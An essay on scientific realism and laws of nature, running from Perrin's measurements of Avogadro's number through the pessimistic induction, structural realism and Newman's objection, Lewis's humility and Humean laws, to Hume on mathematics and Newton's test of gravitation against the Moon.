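A single measurement of N tests very little, because Perrin could have put any displacement Chaudesaigues found for his grains into Einstein's formula and obtained some value for N. But that value then determined what the measurement of helium from radium should show. If molecules exist, the two methods must agree because both count the same thing; otherwise, there is no obvious reason why the motion of resin grains and the helium from radium should give the same number.

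Suppose, for illustration, that molecules do not exist, and that each method of estimating Avogadro's number could have given any value between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶, with each power of ten equally likely. A second method would then land within a factor of two of the first about one time in ten. Six methods besides the first would all land that close to it about one time in a million.

The calculation assumes that the methods do not share their errors. Perrin stressed this independence, pointing out that nobody had made the helium calculation until he had published his own results. His two main Brownian methods are less independent, because both use the radius of the grains. But the displacement formula uses the radius itself, while the height formula uses the grain's volume, which depends on the radius cubed. A 10% error in the radius would therefore shift the displacement result by about 10% and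 the height result by about 30%, so their agreement also supports his measurement of the radius. The estimate from the blue of the sky adds much less support, because its range of 3 to 15 includes almost any plausible value.

The agreement strongly supports the claims that matter comes in separate units and that a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ of them. The value Perrin thought most probable, 7.05 × 10²³, is still about 17% above the modern one. The agreement did not show what molecules or atoms are like inside, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that scientists accepted atoms before anyone understood what they were.

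Perrin also saw how a determined sceptic could respond. Since two of his formulas contain the same N, the sceptic can combine them to eliminate it. This leaves an equation that doesn't mention molecules and relates only measurable things, such as the thinning of a suspension with height and the infrared light of a hot body. The sceptic can accept every such equation, but she then has a long list of exact connections between unrelated phenomena and no explanation of why they hold.

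### The argument from miracles

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about science as a whole. *New thinking about scientific realism* quotes his 1975 remark that realism is "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". Successful theories predict things that nobody had observed, often very accurately. We should expect this success if the theories are roughly true of unobserved things, whereas it would be an enormous coincidence if they were badly wrong. Putnam concludes that they are probably at least roughly true.

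The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it persuades only people who think that explaining a fact well is a reason to believe the explanation. Constructive empiricists, who believe only what a theory implies about observable things, reject that inference. Someone who accepts it can still ask whether a theory's truth is the best explanation of its success, and the answer depends partly on how often false theories have succeeded.

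### Successful theories that were false

People were arguing from the failures of past science well before Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a dispute in Paris in the 1890s about the "bankruptcy of science", in which Leo Tolstoy and others predicted that current theories would be abandoned as earlier ones had been. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an example of scientists wrongly predicting that something would never be discovered. In 1823 two scientists had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood. Forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin.

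The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the argument from past failures its best-known form in 1981. He listed theories that had succeeded in their day and turned out to be false, including:

- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy
- the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance called phlogiston
- the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid
- the ether that supposedly carried light

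Laudan claimed that for every successful theory we still accept, one could find six successful ones whose central entities do not exist. As an induction, his argument implies that current theories are probably false too. Stathis Psillos proposes a more modest reading. If false theories have often succeeded, then success is not a reliable sign of truth, and Putnam's argument loses its main premise.

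The induction is weak. Laudan did not say how he arrived at six to one, and it isn't clear how to count theories. He chose his examples because they had failed, and some, such as the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, never had successes like Perrin's. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi randomly sampled 40 theories and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. That result doesn't settle much either, since recent theories have had less time to fail.

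Peter Lewis found a further mistake. Suppose only 20 theories in 1,000 are true, and all the true ones succeed, as do 5% of the false ones. Then 49 false theories succeed along with the 20 true ones, so most successful theories are false. Success is still good evidence of truth, because it raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. The example is also a problem for Putnam, because it shows that even if few false theories succeed, a successful theory may still be more likely false than true when true theories are rare enough.

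Laudan's modest argument is harder to answer, because later philosophers have found better examples. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits, correctly predicted the colours of light that ionised helium gives off. Physicists have since given up the orbits, so the correct prediction did not prove every part of Bohr's theory.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

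Scientists usually accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they know of. Kyle Stanford objects that this method works only if they have considered the true theory, and he argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. Newton's contemporaries, for example, never considered general relativity, although it would have fitted the evidence they had. If Stanford is right, today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives, and the best explanation they know may be false.

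Stanford's objection is stronger than the claim that some rival theory might always exist, because he can point to actual rivals that scientists later adopted. It is strongest against theories about things that people can only infer through a long chain of reasoning, such as the earliest moments of the universe. It is weaker against the belief in molecules, because an alternative that nobody has thought of would still have to explain why so many methods give the same value for Avogadro's number. It is hard to see how it could do so without about 6 × 10²³ separate units of some kind in every mole, although it might describe those units very differently.

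### Believing only the parts that did the work

Many realists respond to the false theories by no longer claiming that a theory's success supports all of it. Psillos (1996) calls this strategy *divide et impera* (divide and rule), and Philip Kitcher developed a version of it independently. On their view, a successful prediction supports only the assumptions that produced it. If later theories still include those assumptions, the failure of the rest does not count against realism.

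Newton calculated the speed of sound as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density. This is about 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought of heat as a fluid, corrected the formula to √(γP/ρ), where γ is about 1.4 for air, and got roughly the right answer. His correction assumes that air warms up when a sound wave compresses it and that the heat has no time to escape, both of which physicists still believe. Nothing in the calculation requires heat to be a fluid, so its success never supported that part of the caloric theory.

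Stanford objects that this is too easy with hindsight. Realists use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so naturally the two match. Psillos replies that people can identify the parts that produce a theory's success without knowing what theory will come next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds of this turning per century (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree), and astronomers knew that this came from his law of attraction and the pull of the other planets. Einstein therefore set out to recover the law, and then explained the remaining arc-seconds, about 43, by the curvature of spacetime.

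The reply works for Mercury, but scientists have not always been able to tell which parts of their theories were unnecessary for their predictions. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves could not exist without an ether to carry them. Timothy Lyons also objects that the rules for identifying essential assumptions are vague. Peter Vickers proposes a more precise rule, under which we withhold belief from any assumption that could be replaced by a weaker one in the derivation. But he worries that this may leave only a theory's mathematical structure to believe.

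The selective realist can therefore explain how caloric and the ether succeeded without being real, which defeats Laudan's claim that success has no connection with truth. She has much more trouble predicting which parts of today's theories will last. Predicting this is easier than usual for molecules. John Dalton, who revived the atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, wrongly thought atoms were indivisible. Perrin's calculations depend on there being a definite number of separate units, whether or not those units can be divided, and every later theory of matter has kept that number.

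### Knowledge gained and ignorance postponed

Hume wrote that the most perfect natural philosophy "only staves off our ignorance a little longer". A defender of Hume can accept atoms, curved spacetime and the chemistry of bread and still agree with him. The attraction between opposite charges explains why salt holds together, but physicists measure the size of an electron's charge rather than derive it from anything deeper. Einstein's equation describes how much matter curves spacetime, but doesn't explain why matter curves it at all. A deeper theory might explain both, but it would have unexplained laws of its own.

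Realists claim that people have gained knowledge at each step, whether or not the steps ever end. This seems right for molecules. Boyle did not know what produces the pressure of air, and physicists now do. The questions that remain, such as why electrons carry the charge they do, are different from his.

The two claims are compatible, but they need different evidence. The realist has to show that particular hidden causes exist, and for molecules, the agreement among Perrin's measurements is about as strong as anyone could reasonably ask for. To defend Hume, one has to show that every law we reach needs further explanation. The discovery of molecules doesn't count against this, because it depends on laws of motion and electricity that people accept only because experience supports them. Nor does our not knowing why those laws hold give us a reason to doubt that molecules exist.

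## The views that science reaches only structure, or that nothing lies behind the laws

Peter Vickers worried that a realist who believes only the indispensable parts of a theory may end up believing only its mathematics. Structural realists, who think scientists learn only the relations among unobserved things, accept that outcome. Their favourite example is a theory of light whose equations physicists still use, although they have given up its account of what light is.

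### Fresnel's equations and Maxwell's

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light consists of waves. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle, because the waves that pass the disc's edge all travel the same distance to that point and arrive in step. This seemed absurd, but another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

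Fresnel took light to be a vibration of the ether, a substance thought to fill all space. By the early 1820s he had concluded that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, like a wave along a shaken rope. A fluid cannot carry such waves through its interior, because it doesn't spring back when its layers slide past one another. The ether therefore had to behave like an elastic solid, but it was hard to see how planets could move through such a solid so freely.

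Fresnel used this picture to calculate how much light a surface reflects. Suppose a ray in air meets glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at a smaller angle r. The law of refraction relates the angles by sin i = n sin r, where n is about 1.5 for glass. Consider light that vibrates parallel to the surface. Let the size of the incoming vibration be 1, and let ρ and τ be the sizes of the reflected and transmitted vibrations. Fresnel assumed that the ether moves equally on both sides of the surface, and that the reflected and transmitted light together carry all the incoming energy:

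1 + ρ = τ

cos i (1 − ρ²) = n cos r τ²

Dividing the second equation by the first gives cos i (1 − ρ) = n cos r τ. With the law of refraction, this leads to:

ρ = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

The minus sign means that reflection reverses the vibration. A ray that arrives at 45° continues at about 28°, so ρ is about −0.30. Brightness depends on the square of the vibration, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light.

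In the 1860s Maxwell proposed that light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. In his theory, the electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + ρ = τ. The magnetic field along the surface must also be the same on both sides, which gives cos i (1 − ρ) = n cos r τ. The result is Fresnel's formula again, except that ρ and τ now measure electric fields rather than movements of the ether. Maxwell still believed that an ether carried the fields, but the derivation doesn't depend on one, and physicists gave up the ether after Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

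The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that Fresnel had therefore been right about what mattered. Massimi (2010), in *Structural Realism*, quotes Poincaré's 1902 remark that Fresnel's aim was to foresee optical phenomena, not to find out whether there is really an ether. Poincaré held that the two theories express the same "true relations" and contradict each other only in the images they attach to those relations. He traced the agreement to principles common to both, such as the conservation of energy, which Fresnel's derivation uses. But he regarded such principles as useful conventions that no experiment could refute. Massimi argues that he was therefore not claiming that the equations refer to something real where the word "ether" had failed to, as later structural realists do claim.

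The philosopher John Worrall revived Poincaré's idea in 1989 as a way to accept both Putnam's argument from the success of science and the record of failed theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he found continuity between Fresnel's theory of light and Maxwell's "of form or structure, not of content". On Worrall's view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it got the structure of light right, and later physicists abandoned its account of what light is.

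Equations rarely survive a change of theory as exactly as Fresnel's did. More often they survive as approximations, as Newton's law of gravitation does in Einstein's theory. Sometimes a classification survives rather than an equation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston treated burning, breathing and the conversion of heated metals to powder as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Chemists who explained burning by oxygen kept this classification, although phlogiston does not exist.

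Sceptics can explain why equations survive without appealing to realism. Any new theory has to reproduce the old one's correct predictions, so some of the old mathematics is likely to return. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's suggestion that keeping structure may be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". The reflection formula is open to this reply because it relates measurable amounts of light, so even someone who believes in nothing beyond measurements can accept it. To be a realist, Worrall has to say that the equations also describe relations among things that nobody observes, and an objection from 1928 suggests that this claim may have almost no content.

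### Newman's objection

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell defended a strict form of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we directly know only our own experiences, but can assume that differences between experiences come from differences between their causes. If we hear notes of different pitch, the stimuli that produce them must form a series that matches the series of pitches. We can infer how the causes are arranged, but not what they are like. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

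Newman begins by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Suppose Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Cora, Cora knows Dan and Dan knows Ann, but the other two pairs have never met. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring with the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

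Structural claims can be important, and Newman's example is the claim that matter consists of atoms. One can describe the London Underground by drawing a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. Similarly, he suggests, matter consists of atoms if we can describe it well by first describing certain clusters separately and then showing how they fit together. He thought that whether matter can be described this way was a real question and that the evidence favoured atoms.

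Newman objects to Russell's further claim that we know nothing but structure. Suppose someone tells us that some relation arranges a cup, a coin, a key and a leaf in a ring. The list of pairs cup-coin, coin-key, key-leaf and leaf-cup is such a relation, because the logic Russell used counts any list of pairs as a relation. This list exists whatever the objects are like, so the statement tells us only that there are four of them.

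The claim that acquaintance arranges four people in a ring is different, because it could easily be false. It is informative because we know what acquaintance is. Russell could not make a similar claim about the unobserved world, since he held that we know only the structure of its relations. Newman concludes that if Russell were right, science could discover only how many things that world contains.

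Newman considers the reply that only "real" relations count, not ones we make up by listing pairs. He answers that real relations are too easy to find. If we know one structure that the objects have, we can use it to name each object. If we name the four objects a, α, β and γ, for example, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that joins a to each of the others. With suitable names we could produce any other structure. We could count only important relations, but nobody can judge a relation's importance while knowing only which things it joins.

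Most readers think Russell admitted, in his letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, that his own claim about structure had been either false or trivial. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

Later structural realists state their view with a device from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. They write out a theory as one long sentence, replace every word for something unobservable with a variable, and claim only that something fits:

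∃t₁ … tₘ Π(O₁ … Oₙ; t₁ … tₘ)

Here Π is the theory, the O's are its words for observable things, and ∃ means "there exist". For example, "Electrons make this screen glow" becomes "There is some kind of thing that makes this screen glow". Newman's objection still applies if we also replace the words for unobservable relations. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent, everything it implies about observable things is true, and the world contains enough objects. So someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence believes hardly more than someone who believes only the theory's predictions about observable things.

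The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several replies from structural realists. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi would replace only words such as "electron" and keep words such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. They also suggest counting only natural or causally significant relations. Demopoulos answers that even if words such as "extended" are kept, the Ramsey sentence asserts less than the theory, and that theories make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that the Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content but argue that this is enough for a kind of realism. James Ladyman and Steven French take the more radical position that structure is all there is. They reject the idea that a relation is just a list of pairs, so Newman's argument doesn't apply to them, but they have to explain how relations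 can exist without things that stand in them.

Restricting the claim to causal relations seems the best reply. Perrin's measurements support the claim that molecules strike resin grains, a much stronger claim than that some relation holds between them. But a structural realist who gives this reply claims to know what kind of relation holds, so she has given up Russell's view that we know only structure. Newman recommended a retreat of this kind. He thought Russell should admit that we know at least one relation directly, being next to something in space, time or the order of causes, but he warned that critics would then ask why we cannot know other things directly too.

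### If two basic properties swapped roles

A structural realist who makes this concession can still hold that we know what things do without knowing what they are in themselves. In *Kantian Humility* (1998), the philosopher Rae Langton attributes a view of this kind to Immanuel Kant. On her reading, when Kant says we can't know things in themselves, he means we can't know their intrinsic properties, which they would have even if nothing else existed. We learn about things only from how they affect us and one another, and she takes Kant to hold that this doesn't reveal these properties.

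Physics seems to fit this picture. Textbooks explain electric charge by what charged things do: like charges repel, unlike charges attract, and moving charges produce magnetic fields. They don't describe what charge is apart from this behavior. Philosophers use the word "quiddity" for the inner nature that supposedly makes a property the property it is. The philosopher David Lewis argued in "Ramseyan Humility" (2009) that we can never know which properties with such natures underlie physics.

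His argument starts by supposing that physicists have finished their work and have a complete, true theory:

1. The theory's words for basic properties, such as "charge", mean whatever property fills a certain role in the theory.
2. We can replace these words with variables to form a Ramsey sentence, which implies every observation that the theory implies.
3. Any evidence for the theory is therefore equally evidence for the Ramsey sentence.
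4. Different properties could have filled the same roles. Mass and charge, for example, could have swapped everything they do.
5. The Ramsey sentence would be true after the swap too, so no observation can show which property fills which role.

People in the swapped world would see the same stars and lightning, and their physics books would match ours word for word, but they would use the word "charge" for the property we call mass. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a variant in which a different quantity, "schmass", replaces mass in a world with the same structure.

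Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, agrees with Lewis that such swaps are possible but thinks the conclusion is only ordinary scepticism on a smaller scale. A sceptic can argue in the same way that we don't know we have hands, because we couldn't tell if we were dreaming. Schaffer argues that whatever answers this sceptic will also answer Lewis. Some philosophers say that real hands explain our experience better than a dream does, and they can add that no swap explains the behaviour of matter better than a swap does. Others say that we perceive the world directly, and they can claim that we perceive charge when we put a finger in a socket.

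The appeal to better explanations works less well against swaps than against dreams. A lifelong dream that imitates a stable world needs a further explanation for its stability. The swapped world has as many basic properties as ours and laws of the same form, so it is hard to see why it is a worse hypothesis. *Three Arguments For Humility* points out that Lewis also relies on familiar principles about meaning. If our words pick out basic properties only by their roles, we may be unable even to form a thought about which property fills a role, and a reply to the sceptic who doubts that we have hands would not help with that.

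The dispute also depends on what it takes to know which property something is. By any everyday standard, a physicist who can measure charge and say what it does knows which property charge is. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* defends Lewis's stricter standard as legitimate, in reply to Ann Whittle, who proposed a more lenient one. By the stricter standard, science fails at something many realists want from it. Leuenberger (2010) says in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* that one of science's ambitions is to discover the fundamental properties, and that this ambition must remain unfulfilled if Lewis is right.

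Lewis's conclusion makes no difference to prediction as long as the roles stay the same. The pressure of the bicycle tyre on a hot day depends on what molecules do, and swapping inner natures would not change that. Knowing the natures wouldn't help either, because on Lewis's view a property's nature does not determine what it does. A person who knew the nature of charge would still need experiments to learn that like charges repel. If the roles themselves changed tomorrow, many predictions would fail, but that possibility is part of the problem of induction. Lewis's unknown natures are also not the ultimate causes Hume had in mind. They do not explain why the laws hold, since other natures would have fit the same laws equally well.

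### Doing without hidden causes

Some philosophers have denied that science should look for anything that produces the laws. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, who founded positivism in the 1830s, held that people had explained events first by gods and then by abstract forces. He thought that mature science gives up the search for causes and looks only for laws, meaning constant relations between phenomena.

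Comte, like Hume, was wrong about where science would stop. In 1835 he wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found that each element produces its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers began to identify the elements in stars from their light. Comte's mistake doesn't refute his advice to look for laws, and Kirchhoff and Bunsen relied on a law.

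The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach held that the aim of science was economy of thought. In nature, he wrote, there are only particular cases of refraction, and the law of refraction is a rule that saves us from remembering them all. He applied the same standard to atoms, regarding them as at best a useful aid to thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists who shared such doubts blamed the disorder of late nineteenth-century physics on the search for causes. They preferred theories like thermodynamics, which relates heat, work and temperature without describing any hidden mechanism. Poincaré had opposed atomism and accepted it after Perrin's experiments, but he still held that we know hidden things only through their relations.

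The logical positivists of the 1920s and later held that a claim has meaning only if observation can bear on it. For them, saying that electrons exist means that the concept of an electron has definite logical connections to what people can observe. They also treated causal explanations as arguments from laws. For example, they would explain a rise in a tyre's pressure by citing the gas law and the warming of the air, which together imply the rise without any mention of a hidden power.

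Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), is more cautious. He takes claims about electrons literally, as either true or false. But he holds that to accept a theory, a scientist need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. She can use the theory of molecules every day and remain undecided about whether molecules exist. He argues that an empiricist can naturally stop at this weaker belief, because it commits her to the same predictions as believing the theory is true.

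Van Fraassen's position still carries risk. A theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about all observable things, including those nobody has yet observed, so a constructive empiricist relies on induction as much as a realist does. She also has to say what counts as observable. Van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter, since an astronaut could see them up close with the naked eye, but not a particle we can detect only with instruments. Critics find it strange that human eyesight should determine what it is reasonable to believe. Like the determined sceptic, she also cannot explain why Perrin's measurements agree. Van Fraassen doesn't see this as an objection, because he doesn't think we need an explanation.

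### Laws as the best summary of events

Van Fraassen is undecided about much of what lies behind the phenomena. In Lewis's theory, nothing lies behind the laws. He described the world as a mosaic of all the facts about which basic properties occur at which places and times, and the laws as the best summary of those facts. On this view, two worlds with exactly the same events cannot have different laws.

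Lewis proposed that the laws are the regularities that follow from whichever true system of statements best balances simplicity and informativeness. A balance is needed because a list of every event that ever happens would leave nothing out but be hopelessly complicated, while the single statement "something happens" would be simple but almost useless.

The competition separates laws from accidents. Perhaps no solid sphere of gold anywhere in the universe is a kilometre wide, and certainly no solid sphere of uranium-235 is. The uranium fact follows from the physics of nuclear chain reactions, which would blow the sphere apart long before it reached that size, and any good summary of the world includes that physics. The gold fact, if it is one, follows from nothing so general, and adding it would lengthen the summary without making it much more informative.

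The summary can also include probabilities. In *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, Loewer considers a long series of measurements on electrons, each of which comes out "up" or "down" in no obvious order. Listing the results would take a lot of space. We can instead say in one line that each result has a probability of one half, independently of the others, and still know what to expect of the series as a whole. On this view, the probabilities in the laws are those that shorten the summary in this way while keeping it informative.

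Lewis's account has trouble measuring simplicity, since a system can look simple merely because someone has invented words that make it short. To prevent this, Lewis required every system to use words for natural properties, such as mass, which assumes that some properties are basic in nature itself. There is also no guarantee that one system will be better than all the others. Loewer thinks the successes of physics are a reason to expect that our world has a very good summary, but he grants that if it had none, it would have no laws on Lewis's account.

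### Can a summary explain what it summarises?

We usually think laws explain events. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong objected that a mere regularity cannot do so. Suppose we ask why every unsupported stone we have seen has fallen, and someone answers that all unsupported stones fall. This answer repeats what we wanted to explain and adds a claim about stones we haven't seen, which doesn't explain it either. Tim Maudlin similarly objected to Lewis that if the laws are what they are because of the mosaic, they cannot also explain why the mosaic is as it is.

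Loewer replies that the objection confuses two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation states what a fact consists in. Being water, for example, consists in being made of H₂O molecules. A scientific explanation of an event usually shows how it came about from earlier events and laws. On Lewis's account, the mosaic explains metaphysically why a statement is a law. The law, together with the Moon's position last week, explains scientifically where the Moon is tonight. Because these are different senses of "explains", Loewer sees no circularity.

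Marc Lange argues in *Grounding, scientific explanation, and Humean laws* (2013) that the two kinds of explanation are too closely connected for this reply to work. A balloon expands because the pressure inside it has risen. That pressure consists of molecules striking the balloon's wall, so these collisions also help to explain scientifically why the balloon expands. If this pattern holds in general, the facts that make up a law help to explain whatever the law explains. On Lewis's account, the Moon's position tonight is one of the facts that make up the law of gravitation, so that position would help to explain itself. Critics have offered counterexamples to the pattern, and Lange has since made another version of the circularity charge in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* (2023). *Nomothetic Explanation and Humeanism about Laws of Nature* defends Loewer's distinction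 by arguing that scientific and metaphysical explanations have different aims.

Loewer's reply seems good enough for particular events. When an astronomer explains an eclipse, she shows that it fits a simple pattern that also covers the tides and the orbits of the planets, and that is worth knowing even if the pattern is all there is. But Lewis still cannot explain why the mosaic has such a simple pattern, even though he can explain why the inverse-square law counts as a law. On his view, the world contains nothing besides the mosaic that could have produced the pattern.

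Maudlin thinks the laws are basic ingredients of reality that produce later states of the world from earlier ones. Loewer finds this hard to understand, because a law has no location and so cannot produce a state in the way a shout produces an echo, and because if time is continuous there is no next state for it to produce. He suspects that the idea that laws govern events is partly left over from the seventeenth century, when people thought of laws of nature as God's commands. *Humean Laws and Explanation* (Loewer 2019) returns to the assumption that the objection to Lewis depends on, which is that laws can explain only if they govern.

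### Laws that come from powers

In *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007), the British philosopher Alexander Bird argues that the laws of nature come from the properties of things. On his view, a basic property is nothing more than a power to behave in certain ways in certain conditions. Having a negative charge, for example, includes being disposed to repel other negative charges. If the property is just this power, anything that has it will repel a nearby negative charge, as long as nothing interferes. That generalisation is a law, and it holds because of what charge is, so no separate law is needed to govern charged things.

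On Bird's view, mass and charge cannot swap roles, because a property that did what mass does would be mass. If he is right, Lewis's argument for humility fails at its fourth step. Bird is also close to Leibniz in rejecting Hume's claim that we can always conceive of a cause without its usual effect, at least if conceiving of something is supposed to show that it is possible.

Schaffer objects that like charges could attract. A badly informed scientist might believe that they do, and her belief seems false but intelligible. Defenders of powers reply that she is imagining a different property, "schmarge", which resembles charge in other ways. Schaffer answers that they have no independent reason to say this. We would not accept the same reply from someone who denied that a donkey could talk and said we were imagining some other donkey-like animal.

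The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes another difficulty to Frank Jackson. If things have only relational properties, it is mysterious what stands in the relations. Some laws also don't look like powers. The conservation of energy limits what every physical process can do, and it is hard to name the thing whose power it expresses.

Bird's explanation may also seem thin. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep. Saying that electrons repel one another because they have a power to do so seems no better. Bird can reply that the doctor went wrong because opium has ingredients that explain its effect, whereas an electron's charge, as far as anyone knows, does not depend on anything deeper. On his view, explanation has to end with powers of this kind. Even if he is right, we still have to find out by experiment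 which powers there are, as Hume said.

### Could an observation decide between them?

Suppose two electrons approach each other and move apart. Lewis, Maudlin and Bird agree on where the electrons go and on the equation that describes their motion. Lewis thinks the equation is part of the best summary of everything that happens. Maudlin thinks a law produces the motion, and Bird thinks the motion comes from what charge is. Structural realists and van Fraassen instead disagree about how much of this anyone has reason to believe.

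No observation could decide between Lewis, Maudlin and Bird, because each can accept every event that the others accept. Loewer notes that everything basic in Lewis's picture also occurs in Maudlin's, which adds laws and a built-in direction of time. If an experiment contradicted the equation, all three would adopt a new equation and then disagree about that one. This seems to be a real case of permanent underdetermination. The remaining arguments are about what each view explains and how much it assumes to exist. Lewis's view assumes the least but leaves the regularity of the world unexplained. The other two offer explanations, but these yield no predictions of their own, so nobody can test them as Arago tested Fresnel's theory.

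Evidence does bear on some of the other disputes. Structural realists expect future theories to keep the equations of present ones, at least as approximations, so a successful theory whose equations had no counterpart in its successor would count against their view. Mach's doubts about atoms lost most of their support when Perrin published his results. Van Fraassen's view is harder to test, because he and realists disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to believe in things nobody can see.

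Bird, like Lewis, needs induction to trust that the laws will hold tomorrow. He may seem to have more reason for that trust, because on his view charge must always behave as it does, whereas on Lewis's view nothing holds the mosaic together and the next piece could apparently be anything. But the observations so far fit equally well with electrons having a property that acts like charge until midnight and differently afterwards. Bird would say that such a property was never charge, but he would still have to rely on induction to show that electrons don't have it.

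## What mathematics adds to the evidence for a law

Physicists state nearly all the laws of physics as equations. An exact equation can seem better supported than a rule such as "bread nourishes" or "opium causes sleep", since mathematicians can prove things about it. Hume denies that geometry can reveal ultimate causes, but in paragraph 13 of section 4 of the *Enquiry* he describes what mathematics does contribute.

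### Mixed mathematics

In Hume's time, "mixed mathematics" meant mathematics applied to physical things, as in astronomy or mechanics. Hume writes that every part of it assumes that nature follows certain laws. Mathematical reasoning can then help us discover those laws from experience, or work out their effects in cases that depend on exact distances and quantities.

His example is the law of motion that a moving body's force is proportional to its "solid contents" (its quantity of matter) multiplied by its velocity. Physicists now call this product momentum. A 10-kilogram stone moving at 1 metre per second has as much of it as a 1-kilogram stone moving at 10 metres per second. A light body can therefore overcome a heavy one if a machine makes it move fast enough. Suppose a 3-metre lever has a boulder at one end and its pivot 30 centimetres from the boulder. The other end is 2.7 metres from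 the pivot, so it moves nine times as fast as the boulder, and a 20-kilogram weight there balances a 180-kilogram boulder. We can work out the ratio of nine from geometry, but we learn only from experience that a body's force is proportional to its quantity of matter times its velocity.

Leibniz and his followers thought the quantity that mattered was mass times the square of velocity. In the 1720s the Dutch physicist Willem 's Gravesande dropped balls into soft clay and found that a ball moving twice as fast made a dent about four times as deep, as Leibniz's measure implies. Physicists now use both this quantity, in the form of energy, to predict the depth of the dent, and momentum, which is mass times velocity and whose total stays the same when two bodies collide. The two formulas are equally good mathematics, so people needed experiments to learn what each could be used for.

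Hume was right about this, but he may have underrated how much mathematics helps in discovering laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his praise of Newton's method in the *History of England* mentions experiment and caution but not mathematics. He seems to have attended lectures on fluxions, Newton's version of calculus, but nobody knows how much he learned.

### From the planets to the Moon

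Newton's law of gravitation depends heavily on mathematics. One route to it begins with Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period T (the time it takes to go round the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the Sun:

T² = kr³

Here k is the same for every planet. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit. The cube of 5.20 is 140.6, and the square of 11.86 is 140.7.

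Suppose that the planets move in circles at steady speeds. A planet covers a distance of 2πr in a time T, so its speed v is 2πr/T. Its direction changes all the time, and geometry shows that this amounts to an acceleration a towards the centre:

a = v²/r = 4π²r/T²

Replacing T² with kr³ gives:

a = 4π²/(kr²)

The acceleration towards the Sun is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Jupiter's is about 1/27 of the Earth's.

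The Earth has only one moon, so Newton could not compare several moons in the same way. He compared the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 3.84 × 10⁸ metres from the Earth's centre and goes round in 27.3 days, or 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds, so its acceleration towards the Earth is:

a = 4π² × 3.84 × 10⁸ / (2.36 × 10⁶)² ≈ 0.0027 m/s²

A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8 m/s². The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is. If the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance, then at the Moon it should produce an acceleration of:

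9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 m/s²

The steps of the argument have different sources:

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| Planets obey Kepler's third law | Experience |
| A body that nothing acts on moves in a straight line at a steady speed | Experience |
| Motion in a circle requires an acceleration of v²/r | Mathematics |
| Kepler's law then implies an inverse-square acceleration | Mathematics |
| The Moon's distance and period, and the stone's acceleration | Experience |
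| A uniform sphere with inverse-square gravity attracts as if all its matter were at its centre | Mathematics |
| The same force acts on the Moon and the stone | Inference from like effects to a like cause |

Someone could accept the whole table and still not know what gravity is, which Newton declined to say, so Hume's claim about ultimate causes still holds. But the calculation tests the law rather than just restating the observations. Nobody had used the Moon's period to work out how fast stones fall, so the two accelerations could easily have disagreed.

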